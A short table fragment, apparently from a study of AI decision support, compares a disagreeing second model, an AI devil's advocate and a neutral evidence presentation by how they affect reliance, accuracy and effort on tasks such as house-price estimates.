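| A disagreeing model's explanation | Lower | Probably higher | A second model to build and run |
| A devil's advocate in a group | Unknown | Unknown | An AI that follows the whole discussion |
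| Evidence for every option, with no recommendation | Lower for house prices (74% to 53%) | Higher for house prices (18% to 24%) | No extra time for house prices, slower for incomes |
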